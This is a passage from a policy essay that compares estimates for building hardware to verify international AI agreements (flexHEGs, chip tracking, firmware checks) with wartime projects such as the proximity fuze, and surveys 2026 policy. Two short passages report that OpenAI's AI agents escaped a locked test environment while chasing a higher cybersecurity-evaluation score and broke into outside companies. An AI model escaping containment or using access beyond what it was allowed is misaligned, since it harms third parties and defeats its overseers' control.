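Another estimate from 2026, based partly on conversations with semiconductor companies, covers only the time needed to make a change that engineers already understand. It puts the time for a new die at more than two years. Even if Nvidia accepted the change immediately, the feature would first appear in the Feynman chips planned for 2028. This timeline is consistent with Rubin's, which took 12 months or more to go from tape-out to paid shipment, after the design work. Adding a small processor to a circuit board might take a few months,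 though a change to the memory could take longer because memory is scarce. A firmware update would take one or two months.

These shorter times are useful only if somebody knows what the update should do. Baker and colleagues list the problem of disguised models and data as open, and a two-month release schedule is not an estimate of when anyone will solve it.

A location check is much closer to ready. Ansari traces the estimate of under $1 million to Brass and Aarne, whose figure covers setting up and maintaining several dozen trusted servers for several years. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting article written in early 2026, Nvidia seems to have already added optional location verification. This is some evidence that the short estimates for firmware are realistic, at least for a simple feature that the owner is willing to use.

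### Hardware added around the chip

Several of the estimates are for a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a sealed enclosure with a secure processor. Petrie and colleagues proposed it in August 2024 and expected it to take several years of research. Developers demonstrated an early prototype that November.

Scher and Thiergart, writing the same month, thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, not counting the time needed to install it on existing chips. The two estimates are compatible because Petrie and colleagues wanted a production-ready device that could withstand attack by a state, while Scher and Thiergart were describing one particular version.

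Scher and Thiergart also argued for starting some work early because it needs a lot of serial time, including flexHEGs, tracking systems for chips, and data centers that rival governments both trust. Such a data center would let inspectors rerun part of a declared job and compare the results. But each government would first have to satisfy itself that the machines contained nothing hidden, and hiring more programmers would do little to speed that up.

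IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, proposes a three-year program costing about $30 million. The program would end with a mature prototype that works in a realistic setting, which is level 5 or 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Industry would then turn the prototype into a product. Ansari counts only levels 7 to 9 as deployable, so engineering work would remain even if the program met all its goals.

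Ammann and Dalrymple suggest two ways to organize the program. DARPA, the U.S. military's research funding agency, could pay several teams to try different designs in parallel, or a single nonprofit could do all the work with a fixed goal and deadline. The nonprofit might work faster but explore fewer designs. Ammann and Dalrymple advise against scattered academic grants because they expect these would produce slow work with little relevance to the latest chips.

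A 2025 flexHEG roadmap gives the most detailed breakdown of the work. It divides the job into four projects for a hypothetical outside group with $10 million to $100 million.

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 |
| Secure processor | 12 to 44 |
| Accurate record of the chips' calculations | About 24 |
| Software to check that record against the rules | 4 for basic rules, 10 or more for harder ones |

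With only the basic rules, the work adds up to 42 to 82 person-years. At its peak, the Rad Lab's staff of 3,897 put in that much work in about a week. Forty engineers could finish in one to two years if they could divide the work perfectly, but the roadmap allows two to four years before deployment. Each project relies on the one before it, although much of the work can overlap, and engineers still have to combine the results and have outside testers attack them.

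The roadmap's estimate of two to four years also depends on the secure processor being easy to integrate. Its first choice is to put the processor on the network card that connects a server to other machines, because outsiders could modify the card more easily than the AI chip. If the card turned out to be unsuitable, the feature would have to wait until chipmakers built it into a later product.

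*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, proposes putting a device on the link between a data center and the outside world, rather than in chips or servers. The device would record traffic so that inspectors could check it later. A data center has far fewer such links than chips, so manufacturers would need to make fewer devices. However, the design is only schematic, and the device couldn't directly observe what the chips inside the data center send to each other.

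### Estimates for a whole inspection system

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that checking an agreement on AI work in data centers appears possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. One way would be to install single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers and build a mutually trusted data center to analyze the results.

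In their summary of different agreements, they estimate what governments could verify after five years of serious effort. They think governments cannot verify rules on data-center computing today but could by then. An agreement to detect and respond to emergencies involving AI would only "maybe" be verifiable, and the prospects for verifying rules on AI weapons would remain limited.

Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions about how hard the task would be. For example, they assumed that developers could train a large model across distant sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to monitor small data centers too. These assumptions make the proposal more likely to work under bad conditions, but the schedule is not cautious, because it depends on governments making the effort.

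Also in July 2025, Baker and colleagues described much of the same work but gave no dates for it. They interviewed 18 experts and described six largely separate ways to check an agreement. Three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and could provide some evidence with little preparation. The other three use chip features, network taps or sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade those three until research has advanced substantially. To advance that research, they call for funding, pilot programs and red teaming, in which experts try to break a design.

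Pilots and red teaming make a schedule harder to predict, because nobody knows in advance how many rounds of attack and repair a design will need. This may be why Baker and colleagues gave no dates. The benefit of testing is that if testers break a network tap in a pilot, its designers can change it before a factory makes 50,000.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a gradual route, also without firm dates. Companies would first better protect their models from theft with existing chip features, special network cards, locks and cameras. Governments might then require that equipment in some data centers. If they later wanted an international agreement, they could use the installed equipment as a temporary solution while experts from each side examined the design and dismantled sample parts. This would save time because installation would begin before governments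 agreed on a treaty, but it relies on companies wanting much of the equipment for their own reasons.

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates how long tamper-proof hardware would take to develop and deploy widely. It starts with CNAS's estimate of 4 to 8 years for development and subtracts a year for progress since 2024. It then adds 3 to 5 years to replace the chips in major data centers, for a total of 6 to 12 years from early 2026, assuming substantial funding and help from chipmakers. Its estimate for tamper-evident hardware fitted to existing chips is 3 to 8 years.

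The article turns these into dates of about 2032 to 2037 for tamper-proof hardware and 2029 to 2033 for tamper-evident hardware. Its own ranges would end in 2038 and 2034, so both end dates seem to be a year too early. It adds about a year if chip companies wait for governments to write their policies before starting.

The 4 to 8 years for development is also longer than the 18 months to 4 years in CNAS's summary. According to the article, the CNAS report gives separate times for minimal and ideal solutions, so the longer figure is probably for the ideal one. If the 8 years already included the 4 years of deployment that Ansari cites, the article would have counted deployment twice.

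### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | Hardware | Assumed effort | Time | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry conversations, 2026 | Firmware | Known change, chipmaker's help | 1 to 2 months | Update |
| Industry conversations, 2026 | Extra processor on a board | Known change, chipmaker's help | A few months | Modified board |
| Industry conversations, 2026 | New die | Known change, chipmaker's help | More than 2 years | First shipment |
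| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | One version of flexHEG | Strong political will | Under 2 years | Tested design |
| IFP, undated | FlexHEG | About $30 million | 3 years | Mature prototype |
| CNAS, 2024 | Security module on the chip | Leading chip firms | 18 months to 4 years | Secure product |
| FlexHEG roadmap, 2025 | Parts added to servers, or firmware | $10 million to $100 million | 2 to 4 years | Deployment, if integration is easy |
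| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Monitoring hardware and a trusted data center | Serious effort by governments | "A few years", or 5 in the summary | Working inspection system |
| Ansari, 2026, citing CNAS | On-chip counter | Leading chip firms | 5.5 to 8 years | Wide installation |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, 2026 | Tamper-evident, added to existing chips | Ample funding, chipmakers' help | 3 to 8 years | Wide installation |
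| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, 2026 | Tamper-proof | Ample funding, chipmakers' help | 6 to 12 years | Wide installation |

Most of the disagreement among the estimates comes from differences in hardware and end point. The estimates for a flexHEG prototype are under two years and three years. For wide installation of new chips, the midpoint is 6.75 years in Ansari's range and 9 years in the forecasting article's. The fuze program similarly took 17, 29 or 40 months, depending on which milestone is used as the end point.

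Some of the remaining agreement is not independent, since both of the long estimates for new chips rely on CNAS. The comparison is also rough, because building a prototype that passes a friendly demonstration is very different from building one that survives an attack by an intelligence agency.

CNAS expected the firms that build AI chips to do the large majority of the research, with outside laboratories handling pieces such as enclosures. Ammann and Dalrymple doubt that the industry would do it unprompted and want a publicly backed program to go first. This disagreement affects the schedule, because an outside group can start without Nvidia's permission but may discover late that its device doesn't fit Nvidia's next server.

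If serious work began in October 2026, Scher and Thiergart's device would be tested by October 2028 and IFP's prototype would be ready a year later. CNAS's range for a secure product would run from April 2028 to October 2030. By Ansari's figures, such chips would come into wide use between April 2032 and October 2034. A government that needed evidence in 2028 would therefore have to rely mostly on firmware, simple sensors and human inspectors.

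### Precedents the authors use

Most of the historical comparisons in these papers come from arms control. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) pairs its proposed methods with earlier practices, such as nuclear inspectors' use of satellite images. It says that methods which depend on new hardware may need more research, but doesn't estimate how long that would take. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which new ways of checking missiles helped make possible. These examples are useful for judging whether rivals will accept inspection, but not how fast engineers can build a new device.

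A few comparisons do concern development. CNAS borrowed an idea from vaccine policy, in which a government guarantees a market for a product before anyone has developed it. In CNAS's version, the government would promise chip firms access to export markets if they added certain security features. In *flexHEG*, a recorded talk, Dalrymple (Davidad) said that HACMS, a DARPA project that ran from 2013 to 2017, showed that programmers can write software with no exploitable bugs. That project took four years, covered only software, and ended with a demonstration.

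When people compare AI with the Manhattan Project, they are usually discussing how to build more powerful AI. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a national project could bring forward the growth of computing for AI by about two years. It does not cover ways to monitor that computing.

None of these papers appears to use the proximity fuze or wartime radar as a precedent for verification hardware. The comparison seems to be new, so chip designers and arms control experts have not yet had the chance to criticize it. The papers' schedules are not evidence for the comparison, because they were estimated in other ways.

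### How much the estimates can show

The estimates come from a small group of people. Onni Aarne helped write the CNAS report, the 2024 flexHEG proposal and the Oxford report. Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage also contributed to the Oxford report, as well as to the studies with Thiergart and Baker respectively. Ammann and Dalrymple worked on the flexHEG proposal before writing for IFP. Such overlap is normal in a young field, but it means that six documents agreeing on "a few years" are weaker evidence than six separate groups would be. (The Oxford report has 27 authors and warns that they don't all agree with every claim.)

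Many of the authors also want governments to fund this work soon. It is hard to say which way this would bias their figures, because a short estimate makes the technology look achievable and a long one makes an early start look urgent.

The estimates are hard to test because nearly all of them assume an effort that has not happened. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that work on flexHEGs has stalled. If there is still no secure device in 2030, the reason could be too little effort rather than a mistaken estimate. Unlike most of the other sources, the article also estimates what will happen, not just what could. It puts the chance that AI hardware with full tamper protection will be on sale before 2030 at about 50 percent, or perhaps 15 percent if governments do nothing to encourage it. It describes these numbers as largely intuition.

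The estimates are more useful for showing the order of the steps. Chipmakers can release a firmware change before a new board and a new board before a new die, and a prototype has to exist before anyone can attack it. This order would hold even if every number in the table were off by half.

AI tools may have made some of the older estimates too long. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person, working evenings and weekends with a group of AI agents, who designed a circuit and submitted it for manufacture within weeks. The agents also produced mathematical proofs to help check the design. This is the author's own account of a small project on a shared production run, far simpler than an AI accelerator. Still, such tools could save the most time in design and checking. If those steps took 18 months and manufacture and qualification took another 12, AI agents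 that worked three times as fast would cut the total from 30 months to 18, but no speedup in design and checking could bring it below 12.

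## Present institutions and industry: which wartime conditions exist

### A customer and a reason to hurry

In August 1940, the Navy wanted an anti-aircraft fuze that no one yet knew how to build. Today, neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly ordered an AI-chip feature that the other could rely on. The closest thing to a request has come from people who build AI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of AI development.

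Fortune (2026) calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports the request and stresses that the signers wanted the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now. A naval officer's requirement for a radio fuze was much easier to act on than the letter's request because it described a device.

The signers' employers buy huge numbers of AI chips, so in principle they could ask Nvidia for a verification feature. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests why they might want one: a company that slows down alone falls behind, and verification would let each company see that the others had slowed too. But they face the same problem in buying the feature, because a lone buyer would learn nothing about its rivals.

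The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Baker and colleagues had argued a year earlier that shocks can make rival powers cooperate quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. The July incident was a far smaller shock, and governments have responded to it and to the wider alarm about AI mostly with talks and voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit. It does not commit the companies to build hardware that a foreign government could use.

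The United States and China are at least talking about AI. In September Trump and President Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the details of the channel were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

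The Shenzhen meeting did produce one rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Verification hardware would help little in checking compliance, because a chip's log can record which program ran but not whether an officer reviewed the result before giving an order.

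A limit on the size of training runs would create much more demand. *Pacing the Frontier* allows for such a limit, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts one. Under that proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts large-scale training and verifies the limits partly by tracking AI chips. If the two governments adopted something like it, the feature would have a customer as committed as the Navy was. They could agree to this as early as their next meeting, due in mid-December, but Trump's remarks in Shenzhen make an early agreement unlikely.

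### The market for tracking exported chips

American politicians already want one kind of verification, which is checking where exported AI chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Congress still had to vote on the package.

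Chip tracking could become a commercial market. To track chips, a manufacturer has to give each one an identity that is hard to copy, check where it is, and keep records of who owns it. An arms control inspector would need all of this too. Companies would therefore gain experience with the technology before any treaty existed, much as makers of hearing-aid tubes had gained experience before Section T approached them.

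But the bill is unlikely to pay for much new engineering. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Rehman says she has no legal experience, but the wording is fairly plain. The Navy, by contrast, ordered a device that did not exist. The March text also counts periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism, so Commerce could accept an inspection program that leaves the chips unchanged. A new die takes more than two years, too long for the one-year deadline.

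Nvidia's response suggests that some obstacles to tracking were not technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's own staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

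On 30 November, while Congress was considering the bill, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia had introduced it in 2025 but had not required customers to use it.

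Coverage is still small. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it includes more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia's suppliers could make that many in about ten days at their August 2025 rate. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but has not disclosed any penalty for a cloud company that refuses to cooperate.

The larger limitation is that the United States wants tracking to keep chips away from China, not to exchange evidence with it. On 15 November the United States and several partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which treats AI supply chains as something to protect jointly from "hostile actors", according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). A location tool that lets Nvidia answer American auditors' questions could serve that purpose well, but it would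 give Beijing no reason to believe American claims about data centers in the United States, and it would not show what any chip was computing.

### Money for research and money for production

The known grants for this work are small by wartime standards. In 2024 the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research. Its *Application Announcement* called for projects that would mature the technology for verification between several parties. Longview Philanthropy expected to award $2 million to $10 million through its 2025 *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, for work including designs and prototypes.

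The conversions below adjust the Rad Lab's budget for inflation so that it can be compared with these grants. Consumer prices are roughly 23 times as high as in 1940, 20 times as high as in 1942, and 19 times as high as in 1944, when the laboratory was near its largest.

| Spending | Amount at the time | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Rad Lab's first contract, 1940 | $455,000 | About $10 million |
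| All Rad Lab contracts, 1940 to 1945 | $106.8 million | About $2 billion |
| Navy's commitment to fuze production before tests against a real target, 1942 | $50 million | About $1 billion |
| FlexHEG grants, 2024 | $4.1 million | About the same |
| Longview's expected awards, 2025 | $2 million to $10 million | About the same |
| IFP's proposed program, three years | $30 million | About the same |

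Together, the two philanthropic rounds come to at most $14.1 million, or about 0.7 percent of the Rad Lab's total. But the laboratory worked on more than 100 systems, so its average spending per system was under $20 million in today's money. By that measure, IFP's $30 million is a respectable budget for developing one device. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, it would pay for 100 person-years, more than the 42 to 82 in the 2025 flexHEG roadmap. (The average hides large differences, of course.)

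The research program is therefore affordable, perhaps even for a foundation. A commitment to production is much harder to find. The Navy made one to its fuze manufacturers, so a company that prepared a factory knew it would be paid. The Chip Security Act would instead impose a requirement and leave the industry with most of the cost. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the Act could create new compliance costs for Nvidia. A company that bears such costs has good reason to choose the cheapest method the regulator will accept, which is rarely the most secure.

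The US government is spending heavily on other chip technologies. According to Electronics360, it put $2.01 billion into nine quantum computing companies and chipmakers in May 2026, and in June it awarded $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to develop new materials. The May investment roughly equaled the Rad Lab's entire wartime budget in today's money. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes a broader shift in Washington from subsidizing chip factories to supporting many of the technologies behind AI computing.

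Some of the legal means for quick contracts also exist. The Commerce Department has signed a letter of intent for up to $75 million with Extropic, a maker of experimental computing hardware, though a modern letter of intent may not let a company start spending the way the Navy's did. NIST, formerly the National Bureau of Standards, still has an open call for research, prototypes and commercial products in microelectronics (NIST, 2026), and a verification project might qualify. So officials could decide to provide money and contracts, probably without a new law for the research stage.

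Those officials would face opposition if the decision threatened chip sales. At a hearing in December, Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against one of Banks's earlier export bills. If he is right, Nvidia spent more lobbying against that bill than the 2024 round gave to all its flexHEG projects.

### Two proposals for a public program

IFP argues that the market will not build this hardware by itself, even though many companies could use it. It compares AI to the used-car trade before odometers, when buyers could not tell how far a car had been driven and so were reluctant to pay for a good one. An AI developer that could prove how it had trained a model might sell it more easily to a hospital or bank. But once odometers are standard, everyone in the trade benefits, including companies that did not pay to invent them. IFP also thinks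 no existing company has the right combination of skills, money and incentives.

IFP's program would publish specifications that the industry could agree on but leave production to chipmakers, much as the NDRC was originally supposed to leave it to the Army and Navy. The Rad Lab turned to crash procurement because that arrangement left nobody to make the first few radar sets. IFP's program could also end up without a manufacturer if it delivered a good prototype in 2029 and Nvidia had no reason to use it.

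*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a future in which the US government has taken over the development of the most advanced AI. It recommends a separate project, within a national laboratory, on ways to verify an international agreement. The leading candidate is Sandia National Laboratories, which already works on remote sensing and verification. The laboratory would study existing methods, such as inspections and power monitoring, as well as new hardware. Nvidia would be involved from the beginning, working on the hardware under a defense contract, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to make the company prioritize that contract.

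The arrangement should be faster than using an outside team, which might spend a year finding out which parts of the next chip can still be changed. Nvidia's engineers already know. It also resembles the fuze program, in which a research group set the requirements and tested the results while companies ran the production lines. Congress or the Energy Department could fund a similar verification project now, without the government takeover.

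The weakness of this arrangement is that Nvidia would be designing a device to check the use of its own products. Newport's testing of its own Mark 6 exploder is a warning against letting Nvidia also judge whether the device works. If a national laboratory led the project, it would need the power to reject Nvidia's design and the staff to test it properly by trying to defeat it.

### Several teams, but no one to choose between them

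Engineers are already building parts of what a crash program would need. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a team led by the defense contractor Northrop Grumman that is combining a proven security device with Nvidia's AI chips. The device is supposed to protect stored data and confirm that the surroundings are safe before letting the chip handle critical information. During startup, it also has to resist side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from physical signals such as power use.

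This is similar to the secure processor that Petrie and colleagues want to put beside an AI chip, and their group has built its own cheap prototype. Nvidia has Fleet Intelligence and the confidential computing features in its chips. The three efforts have different purposes, so they are not competing designs. The Pentagon wants to keep an enemy from stealing American data, Nvidia wants to satisfy customers and American regulators, and Petrie and colleagues want two governments that distrust each other to accept the same evidence.

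Tuve could drop the photoelectric fuze because it was meant to do the same job as the radio fuze, which was clearly better at it. Nobody can compare today's projects that way until someone writes a common requirement, but the projects could still share parts. All of them have to protect a secret key and detect tampering, just as the fuzes for shells and for bombs both needed quiet, rugged tubes. But work for the Pentagon is likely to be less open than work for a philanthropic fund, so the sharing may go mostly from the philanthropic projects to the Pentagon's.

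A program director would have several approaches to try. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes hardware built into the chip, hardware added afterwards, firmware changes and software changes. One team could work on each, as separate people took Tuve's eight tasks in 1940, and the two hardware teams could use the same secure processor. DARPA has run competitions of this kind for decades, so parallel teams are available, and a modest budget would fund more.

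It is less clear who could direct the chipmakers. The best evidence that the US government could is its treatment of AI companies in 2026. Fortune reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay a full release and divide it into restricted tiers. An administration that can do this to two of the country's most valuable companies could presumably put strong pressure on a chipmaker too.

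But improving a chip's design requires an understanding of the chip that officials don't need to forbid its sale. Tuve's staff could telephone Crosley and ask for a particular change because they had dug up the shells and knew which part had failed. Tuve's suppliers also had more reason to listen than Nvidia does, because the government was their only customer for fuzes. Nvidia can sell its chips to private buyers without adding any feature.

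The Defense Production Act would give the government some of that leverage. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts necessary for national defense. She was discussing a government takeover of AI development, and she warns that lawyers disagree about how far these powers go without approval from Congress or the courts. A contract for one security feature would be a much smaller intervention and a far more ordinary use of the Act. Still, the government could more easily use the Act to give a contract priority than to make a company assign its best engineers to it.

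Responsibility within the administration is also divided. The March version of the Chip Security Act puts the Commerce Department in charge but requires it to consult the secretaries of state, defense and energy. In November, Commerce issued a rule on foreign access to AI chips at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to Eastland. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick opposed a crackdown on chip smuggling that Trump ordered the same month. Bessent later said that everyone was committed to following the president's instructions. The president could settle such disputes by putting one person in charge, much as Roosevelt gave Bush control of OSRD.

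But no such person could direct China's chipmakers, whose chips a treaty would also have to cover. At best, two programs would agree on a common specification and then work separately, an arrangement with no precedent in the wartime programs.

### Factories, packaging and memory

Industry is better prepared than it was in 1940 in one respect, because the factories that make AI chips already exist and produce millions a year, while the Rad Lab had to teach many of its suppliers how to make radar parts. But only a few companies can make AI chips. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones and does much of the packaging that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of that memory. The machines in the factories also come from a handful of suppliers, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

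These plants are heavily booked, but a feature on the die would use very little of their capacity. Ansari's example needed at most 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors. If the die grew in proportion and each wafer held 0.5 percent fewer chips, a yearly output of 3.7 million chips would fall by about 18,500, or less than two days' production. The fuze program had to build an industry up from 500 fuzes a day to 40,000, whereas a feature on the die would be produced in the same volume as the chip from the first day, with no separate factory.

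The difficulty is getting the feature into the design in time and getting the makers to agree. A new circuit that interacted with the memory would involve Nvidia, TSMC and at least one memory company, each with its own schedule. Because the industry is concentrated, a government would need to persuade only a few firms, but it would have no second supplier if one of them refused or fell behind. Tuve's program had five tube designs from five companies and survived the failure of most of them.

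Devices added to servers would need their own production line, but a fairly small one. Putting one sensor on each rack of Nvidia's 2025 output would take about as many sensors as the number of fuzes American factories made in a little over a day at the end of 1944. Putting one device on each chip would take about as many devices as three months of fuze production. A power meter can use ordinary chips from older factories, so it would not have to compete with AI chips for production capacity at TSMC. A secure processor that had to keep up with all of an AI chip's data would probably need more advanced parts.

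Replacing old chips would be much worse. The 4 million replacements in Baker and colleagues' example would take about 13 months of Nvidia's production at the 2025 rate, and each would displace a chip another customer had ordered. A government could order factories to put the replacements first, much as the War Production Board halted civilian radios, but that would interrupt the industry's main business to make more of the same product. Leaving the old chips in place and monitoring them with sensors would be easier.

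The federal government is funding work on some of the weak points. In July 2026 the Commerce Department announced investments in memory, packaging and other technologies for large AI systems, and took a minority stake in each company it funded. The projects are meant to make AI computing faster and more efficient. They could eventually give the United States more suppliers, but research awards made in 2026 will do little to increase the number of chips or memory stacks that factories can deliver in 2027 or 2028.

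Designers may be scarcer than factory space, since few people understand both AI chips and attacks by a hostile state. AI tools should help. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes how one person with AI agents designed a small circuit in a few weeks of evenings, so a team of 20 specialists can probably do work that once needed a much larger group. With a good specification, agents could try many versions of a design overnight.

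The same AI tools will help people break the hardware. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, and they got into real companies' systems. A crash program could use similar agents to attack its own prototypes and find weaknesses before manufacture. But an attacker can keep using newer AI against a chip for years after its circuits are fixed, so AI tools raise the standard a design must meet even as they ease the shortage of designers.

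### A design that a rival can accept

The Navy did not have to persuade Japan that the proximity fuze worked, and the Allies could improve it without anyone else's permission. A rival must trust a chip feature used to verify a treaty, so a program today would lack this independence, and neither money nor a presidential order could provide it.

Nuclear inspection is easier in this respect. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and so distinguish power-station fuel from bomb material. An AI data center leaves no physical trace of what it has computed, so an inspector would depend on the hardware's own record.

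IFP, Baker and colleagues, and Petrie's group all call for open designs that outsiders can check. Baker and colleagues also list the suppliers as a security problem, because a company could secretly alter a chip for its own government.

Openness could plausibly slow a crash program. If each of Section T's two-day trials had also needed two weeks of review by a rival government, the 29 months the fuze took to reach combat would have allowed about 55 rounds instead of 440. Companies would also resist publishing designs that competitors could copy, and the US government might stop them from publishing anyway. The San Francisco Declaration covers knowledge and software as well as equipment, and its purpose is to keep sensitive technology away from countries such as China.

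However, review would delay some kinds of hardware much more than others. Two weeks of review would add only about 8 percent to the six months that a new die may take to reach customers as a sample, and reviewers could start while the factory was still making the die. The proportional delay would be greatest for firmware and circuit boards, which engineers can change quickly, but those are also the easiest to correct later.

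Openness could also save time by exposing faults early. Because of secrecy, the crews who used the Mark 6 exploder did not know what it was, and the Navy trusted it for 15 years. Tuve was sure that nobody could jam his fuze until an outsider did it in front of his staff. Outsiders might find a fault in a published design within weeks, when its makers could still fix it. An attacker would also learn from the publication, but a government that owned the chips could take one apart anyway. On balance, the wartime record supports openness for anything that must resist deliberate attack.

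A program would not have to publish everything. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that verification research is less sensitive than AI development, so it could have lighter security and include foreign partners. This argument is more convincing for a power meter than for circuits inside Nvidia's newest chip. Baker and colleagues describe devices outside the chip that both governments could vet and whose designers could concentrate on security. The design of such a device could be completely open while most of the AI chip stayed secret, though the two sides would still have to agree on what the chip could send without going through the device.

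Separate devices would also suit the chip industry's growing division between the United States and China. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own chips and supporting technology. The AI Overwatch Act, which Congress may pass with the Chip Security Act, would block sales of newer chips for at least 18 months. If this division continues, a feature built into Nvidia's chips would give China evidence about American computing but give the United States almost none about China's. Chinese companies would have to add an equivalent feature to their own chips, and American inspectors would have to trust a chip made in a Chinese factory. The two governments could more easily agree on one type of sensor and attach it to both countries' chips.

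Rivals have developed instruments together before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union held a Joint Verification Experiment to test ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions, including with seismic waves, while they were still competing to build weapons. The experiment is a good precedent for letting the other side's experts examine equipment and take part in tests, but it is less encouraging about speed, since it came 14 years after the two countries signed the treaty it was meant to verify.
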